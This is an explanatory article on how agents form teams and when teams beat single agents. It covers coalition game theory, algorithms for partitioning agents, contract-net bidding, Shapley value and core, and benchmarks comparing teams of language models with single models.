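# Team Formation and Collective Contribution: How Agents Form Teams and When Teams Outperform Single Agents

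## What a team can add and how the gain is measured

Team formation is the process by which agents join into groups to do something that they could not do, or would do worse, alone. An agent is anything that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. A coalition is any group of agents that acts together, and a team is a coalition working on a shared task. Game theorists study which coalitions stay together and how the members share what they earn. Computer scientists look for fast ways to split many agents into good teams. Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s, and in the last few years researchers have begun to make the same comparison with teams of language models, the programs behind chatbots.

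In *Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues list practical uses for teams, such as sensors that watch an area together, buyers who combine orders to get a bulk price, and power producers who pool their output so that the total is easier to predict. The purpose of the team seems obvious in these cases, but it is often unclear whether a team does better than its best member would alone, and the answer depends a good deal on the standard of comparison.

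### Where a gain can come from

Some tasks need several agents at once. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, mention volleyball, which nobody can play alone. Two movers can carry a wardrobe down a staircase when one mover could not, even with unlimited time. For these tasks, comparing the team with its best member is not very useful, since the best member alone scores zero.

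Team members with complementary skills can do a job better together than any of them could alone. Someone who reads Portuguese but knows no law and a lawyer who reads no Portuguese can together give decent advice on a Portuguese contract. Either could attempt the job alone but would do it badly.

Parallel work often saves only time. Three people searching the three floors of a house for a lost key will find it sooner than one person would, but one person would eventually find it too. Parallel work also improves the result when there is a deadline or too much material for one agent to handle. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) gives the second reason for using several language models, because each can attend to only a limited amount of text at a time and they can divide a long record among them.

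Members can also check one another. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave people a river-crossing puzzle with three couples, a boat that holds three, and rules about who may stay with whom. Of 21 people who worked alone, 13 got the first move wrong, but none of her five groups of four did. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, pointed out that each group apparently had at least one member who could make the move. If each person errs with probability 13/21, a group of four has about an 85% chance of including someone who would get it right, and there is nearly a 50% chance that all five groups would include such a person. The result can be explained without any special group insight if one member of each group saw the mistake and the other three listened.

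### What it costs to work together

Coordination reduces these gains, because a team has to divide the work, communicate and wait, while a single agent does not. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report the classic finding of Ringelmann (1913) that when a group pulls a weight, the average pull per person falls as the group grows. Later experiments traced most of the loss to timing, since people do not all pull at the same moment. Similarly, groups that brainstorm aloud hardly ever produce as many ideas as the same number of people writing lists in separate rooms, even after duplicates are removed. Only one person can talk at a time, and meanwhile the others hold their ideas back or forget them.

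Teams of language models have to exchange messages, resolve conflicts between members who work from different versions of the same thing, and wait for the slowest member. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the extra turns a team takes as a percentage of the turns one model takes on the same task. This overhead was 58% when the members worked separately and a final step merely joined their outputs. When a lead agent (a model that divides the task and assembles the results) directed the others and they also talked among themselves, the overhead was 515%, which means the team took about six times as many turns as one model.

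A less obvious disadvantage of teams is that messages can leave out information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short proof of why this matters. Suppose a single agent sees all the relevant information, C, while the team member who answers sees only a message, M, that a colleague wrote from C. The single agent could write the same message to itself and apply the same rule the team member uses to get from M to an answer. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore never higher than the team member's. The principle behind this is called the data processing inequality.

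The proof is sound, but it rests on two conditions that often fail. First, the single agent must make full use of C, and Tran and Kiela stress that language models use long or noisy texts imperfectly. Second, the message must come only from C. When agents have complementary skills, a colleague who knows something the single agent doesn't can add information to the message that was never in C.

### Three agents, five ways to divide them

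In game theory, a value function combines gains and costs into one number for each possible coalition, the amount that coalition can earn by itself. A single agent counts as a coalition of one. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. Alone, A and B each earn 2 and C earns 1. As pairs, A and B earn 8, A and C earn 5, and B and C earn 5. All three together earn 12.

A partition divides all the agents into teams so that each agent belongs to exactly one. The technical term is coalition structure, and its value is the sum of what its teams earn. Three agents have five possible partitions. The last column of the table shows what happens if meetings, messages and delay reduce what a team of three earns by 4.

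| Partition | Value | Value if working as three costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| A with B, C alone | 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 |
| A with C, B alone | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| B with C, A alone | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| A, B and C together | 12 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

Without the cost, one team of three is best because every merger adds value. A and B gain 4 by joining, and C then adds 3 more than the 1 that C would earn alone. A value function like this one, where merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total value, is called superadditive. Choosing teams is then trivial, because everybody should work together.

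With the cost included, the best partition pairs A with B and leaves C alone, for a total of 9. The pair is worth no more than before, but the trio's value has fallen from 12 to 8, which A and B can earn without C. At a cost of 3, the trio and the pair plus C would be worth the same.

The classical view was that real value functions nearly always look like the middle column, because a merged team can at worst carry on as its parts did before. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) dispute this in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*. Merging may bring burdens of its own, such as communication or an antitrust penalty. A bigger team also has a harder planning problem and may run out of time before solving it. The classical argument assumes that a merged team can keep working as if its parts were separate, but a team that has to meet, plan and report together can't. Some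 value functions are therefore superadditive for some mergers but not others, as in the last column, where A and B should merge and C should stay out.

The value function also assumes that a coalition's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. A and B get their 8 whatever C is doing. If C were using a machine that the pair needed, the 8 would drop, and no single number could describe the pair's value. Sandholm and colleagues argue that many real problems still fit this simple form because outsiders often have no effect on what a coalition can do. Rahwan and colleagues treat the other problems separately, with a function that gives each coalition a value for every way the outsiders could be grouped. Having so many values makes this function much harder to work with.

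### Better than whom?

The example gives the number 8, but for a real team somebody has to measure that number and choose a standard to compare it with. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck illustrate the difficulty with an invented case in which one person pulls 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg. The group outperforms the individual, but nobody would call that a success. The sensible standard, which they call the group's potential, depends on the kind of task. For pulling, it is the sum of what the members pull alone, here about 400 kg. For a roped party on a mountain, it is the pace of the slowest climber. For a problem with one right answer, it is roughly what the best member could do.

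Most of the recent evidence concerns problems with right answers, for which researchers commonly use four baselines. Suppose A, B and C take a ten-question test. A can solve questions 1 to 6, B can solve 5 to 8, and C can solve 1 and 7. None of them can solve 9 or 10.

| Who answers | Questions solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| B alone | 5 to 8 | 40% |
| C alone | 1, 7 | 20% |
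| Average member | | 40% |
| Best member (A) | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| Majority vote, if wrong members agree with one another | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| Perfect selector | 1 to 8 | 80% |

A team shows weak synergy when it outperforms its average member. This is the lowest bar, and clearing it means the team is a better bet than a member picked at random. A team shows strong synergy when it outperforms its best member, which is the comparison that matters to anyone who already knows which member is best and could just ask that one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) also counts a tie with the best member as strong synergy, which makes the test slightly easier to pass.

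Someone who has already solved a puzzle alone can't come to it fresh in a group, so researchers studying human teams recruit separate people to work alone and assign them to "nominal groups" of the same size, whose members never meet. The researchers then compare the real group with either the average or the best member of a nominal group. The choice greatly affects the result. In the experiment behind *The Task Space*, a framework for comparing the tasks that researchers give to teams, real groups beat the average member in 93% of conditions and the best member in 26%.

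### Choosing among answers, and making new ones

The majority vote in the table does no better than the average member. On questions 1, 5, 6 and 7 two members are right, so the vote is right. On 2, 3, 4 and 8 only one member is right, and if the other two make the same mistake they outvote that member. If they make different mistakes there is no majority, and the result depends on how the team breaks the tie. Letting A break ties would give 70%, which is better than A alone, even though the team only chooses among answers its members already had.

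So a team can beat its best member by choosing well. The third baseline is therefore the perfect selector, an imaginary judge who sees every member's separate answer and always picks a right one if there is one. Psychologists call it "truth wins" and language-model researchers call it a "routing oracle". In the example it scores 80%. B is weaker than A and lowers the average, but the selector needs B because B alone supplies 8, and B and C both supply 7. C supplies nothing that A and B don't already have.

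Real teams often fall well short of the perfect selector. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance of three-man air crews. The crews failed to adopt the right answer about one time in ten when the pilot had it before the discussion, and one time in three when the gunner, the lowest in rank, had it. Teams of language models show a similar gap, though they have no ranks. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), a team of four models from different companies answered difficult science questions. At least one member had the right answer to 95.5% of the questions, but the team gave the right answer to 87.4%. In some of the failures, two or more members had been right. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) traces the problem to how the team chooses its answer. A team of different models did far better than a team of identical ones when a judge picked the answer, but no better when the members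 voted.

A perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one member of the group solves the problem. Lorge and Solomon reasoned that if each person solves a puzzle with probability p, a group of k people contains at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In Shaw's experiment, 3 of the 21 individuals (14%) solved the river-crossing puzzle with the couples. The formula gives 46% for groups of four, and three of the five groups (60%) solved it. With so few groups, that difference could easily be luck, as could the smaller one on another of Shaw's puzzles. Shaw's work was a standard citation for the view that discussion makes people better at solving problems, but the results on these two puzzles can be explained without that effect.

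None of the 21 individuals solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, so the formula predicts that no group would, but again three of five did. Lorge and Solomon suggested that a puzzle may have two stages. If one member can get through the first and another the second, the group can finish it even though no member could alone. For the couples puzzle, they assumed that 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. Groups of four would then succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% that Shaw observed. They chose those percentages to fit, so this shows only that pooling could explain the result.

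If the team of A, B and C scores 90%, it has beaten the perfect selector and must have solved question 9 or question 10, which no member can solve alone. A score of 80% or below could come entirely from choosing well among the members' own answers. Only a score above 80% shows that interaction produced an answer no member had beforehand, which could happen simply by combining two partial answers.

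A team that passes this test has added something, but a team that fails it may have too. Suppose the team solves question 9 by working together but gets questions 2, 3 and 4 wrong by following a wrong majority. It scores 60%, no better than A, even though it has produced something new. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) therefore records two numbers for its teams of language models: how often a right answer came up at all, and how often the team went on to choose it.

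### Equal budgets

The worked example simplifies by assuming that a member either can or can't solve a question. Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs. If A solves question 9 one time in five, at least one of four attempts will be right 59% of the time, by the same formula Lorge and Solomon used for four people. If A speaks four times in a team discussion, the discussion may therefore seem to have created an answer that A found only by having more tries.

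The last baseline is therefore the matched budget, in which the single agent may use as much computation or time as the whole team. For language models, the budget is usually counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Tran and Kiela gave one model and five designs of team the same number of tokens for reasoning, so each worker in a chain of k got 1/k of them. The questions required several facts in succession, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for either the single agent or the teams to reason usefully. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and chained questions suit a single train of thought, so the result may not hold for newer models or other kinds of work.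 It does suggest that some of the gains claimed for teams came from using more computation.

Comparing a team and a single agent on equal computation leaves out one real advantage of teams, which is speed. Three people who each search one floor for a key spend as many hours in total as one person searching all three floors, but they finish in a third of the time. Whether this counts as a gain depends on whether anyone is waiting for the key. A comparison on equal elapsed time includes this advantage but ignores how much more computation the team uses.

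None of the baselines makes the others redundant. A team might beat its best member given the same budget and still achieve nothing that a good judge choosing among the members' separate answers couldn't. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues therefore compare their teams with three baselines: the best member, the best member with the team's budget, and a perfect selector.

### Choosing teams, working together, sharing the reward

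All of this assumes the team has already been chosen. Sandholm and colleagues divide coalition formation into three activities: partitioning the agents into teams, coordinating the work within each team to earn as much as possible, and sharing the reward among the members.

The activities affect one another. In the version without the cost, the three agents should work together to earn 12, but C will join only for more than the 1 it earns alone, and A and B will want more than the 8 they can earn as a pair. Many splits meet these conditions, and the agents may disagree about which to choose. Game theorists have proposed several rules for the split, including the core (the splits under which no subgroup would earn more by leaving) and the Shapley value (which pays each agent what it adds on average, over all the orders in which the team could assemble). How the members expect to share the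 reward also affects how hard they work.

The cases cover the three activities in order, first how teams are chosen, then how rewards are shared and how this affects effort, and finally the work inside the team, where the baselines are used.

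## Computing which teams to form

Team formation is simplest when all the agents serve one goal, because they don't have to bargain over shares and each can go wherever it is most useful. But calculating which agents should work together, and on what, quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of agents grows.

### Tasks too big for one agent

In *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, which builds on their 1995 conference paper, Shehory and Kraus (1998) consider a group of agents with a list of tasks, some of which no single agent can do. Each agent has a capability vector, a row of numbers for how much it has of each relevant ability. For example, a robot's vector might be lifting power 3, cameras 1, battery hours 5. Each task has a vector of the same form for what it requires. A team can do a task if the sum of its members' vectors is at least as large as the task's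 vector in every position.

Suppose five robots can lift 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, and three crates weigh 6, 4 and 1. The robots' total capacity and the crates' total weight are both 11, so moving every crate takes every robot's full capacity. The best assignment moves all three crates by sending the two robots that lift 3 to the crate weighing 6, the two that lift 2 to the crate weighing 4, and the weakest robot to the crate weighing 1.

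Five agents can form 31 different teams, few enough for a person to check them all, but thirty agents can form more than a billion. Shehory and Kraus therefore limit team size to k agents. With k = 3, thirty agents can form only 4,525 teams. The agents then run the following procedure among themselves, with no central computer.

1. Each agent lists every possible team of at most k members that includes itself.
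2. The agents share out these teams so that only one of them evaluates each.
3. For each of its teams, an agent adds up the capability vectors, finds the tasks the team could do, and keeps the one with the largest net gain, meaning what the task is worth less the cost of the abilities used and of coordinating. It turns this gain into a cost, which falls as the gain rises, and divides the cost by the number of members.
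4. Each agent announces the team on its list with the lowest cost per member. All of them adopt the lowest one announced, and that team takes its task.
5. The remaining agents strike out every team that includes a member of the new one, re-evaluate any team whose best task has gone, and go back to step 4. They stop when no tasks or agents are left, or when no remaining team would gain anything.

Step 2 is now a research topic of its own. For example, *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) looks for fair ways to divide the evaluations among the agents.

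Computer scientists call a procedure like this greedy because it takes whatever looks best at the moment and never reverses a choice. Suppose the robots that lift 3 and 1 are next to the crate that weighs 4, so they look like the best team available and the procedure assigns them to it. The remaining robots lift 3, 2 and 2. If all three lift the crate that weighs 6, no robot is left for the crate that weighs 1. If one of them takes the 1, the other two can lift at most 5, which is too little for the 6. One crate is left unmoved either way, and if teams are limited to two robots, it is always the 6.

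Shehory and Kraus show that the greedy assignment's total cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the lowest possible, where k is the largest team size allowed. That is 1.83 times for teams of up to three and 2.93 times for teams of up to ten, however many agents there are. The argument comes from work on covering a set at the lowest cost. Suppose each team's cost is split equally among its members, and consider any team of three in the best assignment. When the greedy procedure places the first of those three agents, the whole trio is still available at a third of its cost per member, so that agent's share is at most a third of the trio's cost. The second agent's share is at most half, and the third's is at most the whole. This holds only if the agents left over could still do the job for the same cost. With crates they often can't, since a robot that lifts 3 can't move the crate that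 weighs 6 after its partner has joined another team.

A bound on cost also doesn't tell you how much the teams will achieve. Travis Service and Julie Adams took up that question in 2011, in *Coalition Formation for Task Allocation*, and their answer is discouraging. Suppose there are m tasks and no limit on team size. One very lazy method is to have everybody do the single most valuable task and forget the rest, which always secures at least 1/m of the best total. Service and Adams proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than this. (Precisely, none can guarantee to come within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the best total, for any ε above zero, unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently hard problems is easy after all. "Fast" means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

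The hard cases arise when tasks compete for specialists. Suppose two tasks conflict only when both need the same irreplaceable agent. Finding the largest set of tasks that can go ahead together is then the maximum independent set problem, and computer scientists have proved that even a rough answer to it is hard to guarantee.

Limiting teams to k agents makes it possible to guarantee a fixed share of the best total value. If a procedure always takes the most valuable team still available, each choice uses up one task and at most k agents. It therefore rules out at most k + 1 of the teams in the best assignment, none worth more than the team it took, so the procedure achieves at least 1/(k + 1) of that value. Service and Adams modified the procedure of Shehory and Kraus to get a guarantee of this kind, with the same running time. For teams of up to three, the guarantee is only a quarter of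 the best value, but it doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows.

Adding up capability vectors also ignores which robot has each capability. If a job needs a camera and a gripper on the same robot, a team with the camera on one robot and the gripper on another will pass the test but fail at the job. Vig and Adams raised this problem in 2006 when they adapted the method to real robots.

Other kinds of agent can divide a capability more freely than a robot can divide its strength. Shehory and Kraus also let teams overlap, so that an agent with ability to spare can belong to several. Suppose the numbers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 are gigabytes of free memory on five computers, and the jobs need 6, 4 and 1. Giving the 4-gigabyte job to the computers with 3 and 1 now does no harm, because the other three have 7 gigabytes between them and can take the 6-gigabyte job and use the spare gigabyte for the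 last one. The same paper also covers tasks that have to wait for other tasks, and agents that come and go while the procedure is running.

### Dividing everybody up

Much of the later work drops the list of tasks and starts from a value function, as in the example of A, B and C, to find the partition with the highest total value. Those three agents had five possible partitions. A fourth agent can join any existing team or start its own. It has four options when the others are all alone, three in each of the three partitions with two teams, and two when the others form a single team, so four agents have 4 + 9 + 2 = 15 possible partitions. Sandholm and colleagues write this rule as Z(n, i) = i × Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1), where Z(n, i) is the number of ways to divide n agents into i teams.

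| Agents | Possible teams | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 1.4 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 8 × 10²³ |

Comparing every partition becomes impractical at around fifteen agents. Faster methods exist, but Sandholm and colleagues proved that finding the best partition is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them.

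Suppose a school wants to know whether it can hold q club meetings at the same time when some pupils belong to several clubs. This is the set-packing problem, which is NP-complete. If the pupils are agents, and each club is worth 1 and any other group of pupils is worth 0, then a partition worth at least q exists exactly when there are q clubs, no two of which share a member. A method that always found the best partition quickly would therefore also solve every set-packing problem quickly.

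The best-known way to avoid comparing every partition is dynamic programming, which solves small cases first and reuses the answers. It depends on a simple observation: if a partition is the best one for the whole group, then any part of it must also be the best arrangement of the agents in that part, since otherwise you could improve the part and thereby the whole. Write v(C) for what a coalition C earns working together, and f(C) for the most its members can earn in any arrangement. For a single agent, f(C) = v(C). For anything larger,

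f(C) = the larger of v(C) and the best f(C′) + f(C″), over all ways to split C into two parts C′ and C″.

Rahwan and colleagues give an example with four agents, here called P, Q, R and S. Alone, they earn 30, 40, 25 and 45. The table then covers the larger coalitions in order of size.

| Coalition | Together, v | Best split | Best arrangement, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQ | 50 | P + Q = 70 | 70 |
| PR | 60 | P + R = 55 | 60 |
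| PS | 80 | P + S = 75 | 80 |
| QR | 55 | Q + R = 65 | 65 |
| QS | 70 | Q + S = 85 | 85 |
| RS | 80 | R + S = 70 | 80 |
| PQR | 90 | Q + PR = 100 | 100 |
| PQS | 120 | Q + PS = 120 | 120 |
| PRS | 100 | P + RS = 110 | 110 |
| QRS | 115 | Q + RS = 120 | 120 |
| PQRS | 140 | PQ + RS = 150 | 150 |

The last row gives PQ and RS as the best split of the whole group. The earlier rows show that P and Q earn more apart, and that R and S earn more together. So the best partition has P alone, Q alone and R with S, for a total of 30 + 40 + 80 = 150. All four would earn 140 in total if they worked as one team or if each worked alone.

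The program has to consider every way of splitting every coalition in two. Each agent can be in one half, in the other half or outside the coalition, so the number of cases grows like 3ⁿ for n agents. Thirty agents give about 100 trillion splits, counting mirror images only once, and Rahwan and colleagues put the running time at hours on a 2015 desktop computer. The same computer could never have checked all 8 × 10²³ partitions of the thirty agents.

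Some of the work is redundant. In the last row, splitting off P (30 + 120) or Q (40 + 110) also gives 150, because all three routes end at the same partition. A refined version of the method keeps just enough splits to leave one route to every partition, which saves about two thirds of the work. Another algorithm needs only about 2ⁿ steps in theory, but it takes months for fifteen agents because it encodes information in numbers hundreds or thousands of digits long, which are slow to multiply. The refined version of dynamic programming takes a hundredth of a second.

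### Stopping before the end

Dynamic programming gives no answer until it finishes, which is a problem when time is limited. Another approach groups the partitions by team sizes. Four agents can divide in five patterns: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1, and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For each pattern, a program can quickly calculate the most that any partition could be worth by taking the highest value of any team of each size in the pattern and adding these values up. It can also calculate the average value of the pattern's partitions from the average value of teams of each size, and the best partition must be worth at least that much.

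In the example, the most valuable team of one earns 45, of two 80, and of three 120. The pattern 3 + 1 can therefore earn at most 165, and its average is 141.25. The program can immediately discard the pattern 4, because one team of four earns 140, which is less than that average.

Suppose the program next searches 2 + 1 + 1 and finds the partition worth 150. It then turns to 3 + 1. If R is alone, the total is at most 25 + 120 = 145, so the program can skip that partition without looking up what the other three would earn. It can also skip P alone, which gives at most 150. It only needs to check Q alone and S alone, which give 140 and 135. This technique, called branch and bound, drops a branch of the search as soon as its best possible result is no improvement. On problems with random values, it solved cases with thirty agents in seconds. In the worst case, though, the upper limits are so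 loose that the program has to look at nearly every partition.

Sandholm and colleagues showed that a search for the best partition can stop early and still guarantee a fraction of the best value, even if all that is known about the teams' values is that none is negative. The search first checks the single team of all agents and every division of the agents into two teams. These 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions together contain every possible team, so no team is worth more than the best of them. The best partition overall has at most n teams, so the best one checked is worth at least 1/n as much. For ten agents, this means checking 512 of the 115,975 partitions, or 0.44%.

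A search that skips any team can't guarantee that its result is within any fixed factor of the best, because the skipped team could be worth arbitrarily more than all the others.

Examining one more partition, the one with every agent alone, cuts the bound in half. That partition contains every one-member team, so all the one-member teams in the best partition can be counted as a single group. The other teams have at least two members each, so the best partition consists of at most about n/2 groups, each worth no more than the best partition examined. With ten agents, examining 513 partitions is therefore enough to guarantee a fifth of the best value.

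Guaranteeing a larger share of the best value requires examining many more partitions. To guarantee half the best value with nine agents, the method of Sandholm and colleagues examines about 10,000 of the 21,147 partitions, and a later method by Rahwan and colleagues examines about 2,000. These guarantees are pessimistic because they must hold for any possible team values. In the four-agent example, the first eight partitions include one worth 145, although the guarantee is only a quarter of the best value, 150.

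### Twenty-seven agents exactly, or thousands roughly

The fastest exact methods run dynamic programming and the search by team sizes side by side. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, SMART, which uses the fact that dynamic programming can skip splitting teams of some sizes. With four agents, a program that tries to split teams of four and two, but never teams of three, can still reach all five patterns. For each number of agents, SMART uses two sets of sizes, chosen in advance, that together reach every pattern in the least time, and two processes work on them at once. For ten agents, the sets are {2, 4, 6, 10} and {2, 8, 10}. Other processes cover only a percentage of the patterns, in case the best partition is among them, and others search pattern by pattern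 with branch and bound. Each process can discard whatever another has already covered or ruled out.

SMART always finds the best partition. In tests on nine kinds of random values, it was faster than the earlier methods for every number of agents tried. Its worst-case running time depends on the dynamic programming part, which took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents, 205 seconds for 24 and 3,390 seconds (nearly an hour) for 27. The older dynamic programming method used by competing methods needed almost two hours for 27 agents.

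These are good results, but the time still roughly triples with each agent added. At that rate, the worst case would take about a day for 30 agents and about 170 years for 40. Storage is also a problem, since 40 agents can form more than a trillion teams and the program needs the value of each. *Subspace-Focused Search for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) also reports beating earlier exact methods on several kinds of random values. Such gains are useful for 25 agents but don't make the problem feasible for 100.

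Larger groups require giving up the guarantee of finding the best partition. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, present SALDAE, which handles hundreds or thousands of agents. It starts from one partition, compares those reachable by splitting one team or merging two, moves to the most valuable, and repeats. Whenever it finds a new best partition, it also examines the partitions on a path from the old best to the new one, on the theory that good partitions tend to resemble each other. Several searches run at once from different starting points, and a rule for settling conflicts keeps them from examining the same partitions. A user can stop SALDAE at any time and take the best partition found so far.

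For small groups, the answers can be compared with the best partition. With 4 to 20 agents, and no more time than an exact method needed, SALDAE found the best partition in 65.86% of runs on average, compared with 17.36% and 6.48% for two earlier programs for large groups. SALDAE's rate ranged from 26% to 100% across the ten kinds of random values. For several of the kinds where it often missed the best partition, the one it found was still worth more than 99% as much.

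For large groups nobody knows the best partition, so SALDAE can only be compared with other programs that also lack a guarantee. It beat them in most tests and tied in some. This makes it the best choice among the programs tested, but the 99% figure for small groups doesn't necessarily carry over to a thousand agents. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) looks for a compromise, using methods that build a partition greedily or solve a simpler, smoothed version of the problem.

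### Where do the values come from?

The main objection to the approach so far is that it assumes the program can look up what any team would earn. Thirty agents can form about a billion teams, and valuing each one means working out how that team would best do its job, which may itself be a hard planning problem. At one second per team, this would take 34 years, after which SMART could find the best partition in perhaps a day. Rahwan and colleagues concede that looking up any value instantly is "quite a strong assumption", and the tests of SMART and SALDAE avoid the difficulty by using made-up values.

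Sandholm and colleagues showed that, without prior knowledge of the teams' values, a program that skips even one possible team can't guarantee anything about how good its answer is. Researchers have suggested several kinds of prior knowledge that might help.

Computing which teams to form is easier when a team's value depends only on its members' skills. If thirty agents have five skills between them, there are only 32 possible combinations of skills, so there are 32 values to estimate instead of about a billion. In one version, each job requires certain skills and pays a certain amount, and a team is worth the total pay for the jobs its members' skills cover. If there are few jobs, and the pattern of who shares which skill is simple enough, a program can quickly find the best way to divide even a large group into teams. In another version, agents have skills in varying degrees, much like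 capability vectors, and a program has handled hundreds of agents in minutes. There are also fewer values to estimate when many agents are interchangeable. Twenty agents of four types, five of each, can form over a million different teams, but a team's value depends only on how many of each type it has, which leaves 1,295 possibilities.

These descriptions save work only to the extent that they are accurate. If every agent has a skill that no other agent has, there are as many combinations of skills as there are teams, so the descriptions save no work. A list of skills also leaves out whether two members work well together or get in each other's way. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) deals with this for teams of AI agents by defining a team's value on a task as the expected quality of the result minus several costs of working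 together. In this model, redundant or conflicting agents can make the result worse, so using every available agent may be a mistake even if they cost nothing to run. An agent joins when it adds more value than it costs.

Limiting team size is often sensible because larger teams are harder to coordinate, and it can reduce a billion possible teams to a few thousand. But whether large teams are worth forming depends on the work. If a piano takes six people to carry, a search limited to teams of at most four will never find the right team.

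The remaining option is to accept that the values are estimates. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) treats them as random quantities, whereas the classical problem treats them as fixed and known. A program that picks the partition with the highest estimated total tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. If a thousand partitions are all really worth 100, and the estimates are off by up to 10 in either direction, the program will choose one estimated at nearly 110. The more partitions it searches, the more likely it is that the chosen partition came out on top because of an error in its estimate. An exact method applied to rough estimates can therefore miss the best partition, and a method that only finds good partitions may do about as well in practice.

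The example exaggerates the damage, because when all the partitions are equally good it doesn't matter which one the program picks. The program chooses worse partitions when errors are large compared with the real differences between teams. If one partition is worth twice as much as the others, errors of 10% won't stop the program from picking it.

### Putting tasks out to bid

Agents can bid for tasks, so that nobody has to estimate what every team could do. In Reid Smith's contract net protocol, published in 1980, an agent with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it to the others, along with who is eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Agents that are free and suitable compare the announcements they have received and bid on the most attractive. The manager awards the task to one or more bidders, who become its contractors. A contractor can split its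 task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too, and it reports back when it has finished. One of Smith's examples is a network of sensors spread over an area that together track passing vehicles.

The protocol requires each agent to know very little. For example, only the robot itself needs to know how far it is from a crate and how much charge it has left. If a contractor breaks down, the manager can announce the task again. Teams also form without anyone listing the possible teams, because a contractor that can't do a job alone will subcontract the part it can't do.

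However, no agent searches for the best partition, so the result depends on the order of the announcements. If the manager of the crate that weighs 4 announces first, the nearby robot that lifts 3 may win the contract and hire the robot that lifts 1 to help, which leaves one crate behind, as under the greedy procedure. If the crate that weighs 6 had been announced first, and its manager had preferred a small team, the two robots that lift 3 would have taken it and all the crates would have been moved. The protocol provides no way to determine the right order.

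The method also relies on honest bids. That assumption is reasonable when one owner has programmed all the robots, but an agent with its own interests might overstate its costs to avoid the heavy crate.

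## Agents that bargain over who joins and who gets what

Agents with different owners won't accept a partition just because it has the highest total value. Each wants a good share for itself and may leave for a team that offers more, so the agents have to settle the membership and the split together. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used trial and error to train programs to bargain over both. They compared the payments with the Shapley value. The Shapley value and the core are the two standards game theorists most often use for dividing a team's earnings.

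### Paying agents what they add

Without the coordination cost, A, B and C together earn 12. Suppose they enter a room one at a time, and each receives the amount its arrival adds to what the group in the room can earn. If A enters first, it gets 2. B then gets 6, because the pair earns 8, and C gets the last 4. The order matters, since A would get 7 instead of 2 if it came last. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each agent the average of what it would receive over all the orders.

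| Order of arrival | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 14/3 | 14/3 | 8/3 |

For n agents and a value function v, agent i's share is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i).

The argument for calling this rule fair is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the whole reward. Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share, and an agent that never adds anything gets nothing. If the agents play two games, each agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two. This last condition has more to do with consistent accounting than with fairness, so someone who rejects it may prefer another rule.

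### Giving nobody a reason to leave

The core is the set of splits under which every group of agents gets at least as much as it could earn by itself. In the example, the Shapley value is in the core. Each agent gets more than it earns alone, A and B together get 28/3 (about 9.3) when they could earn 8, and C with either of the others gets 22/3 (about 7.3) when that pair could earn 5. Many other splits are also in the core, with A's share ranging from 2 to 7. At 7, the other two get exactly the 5 they could earn without A. The core rules out splits that would break up the team, but the agents still have to bargain over which of the remaining splits to use.

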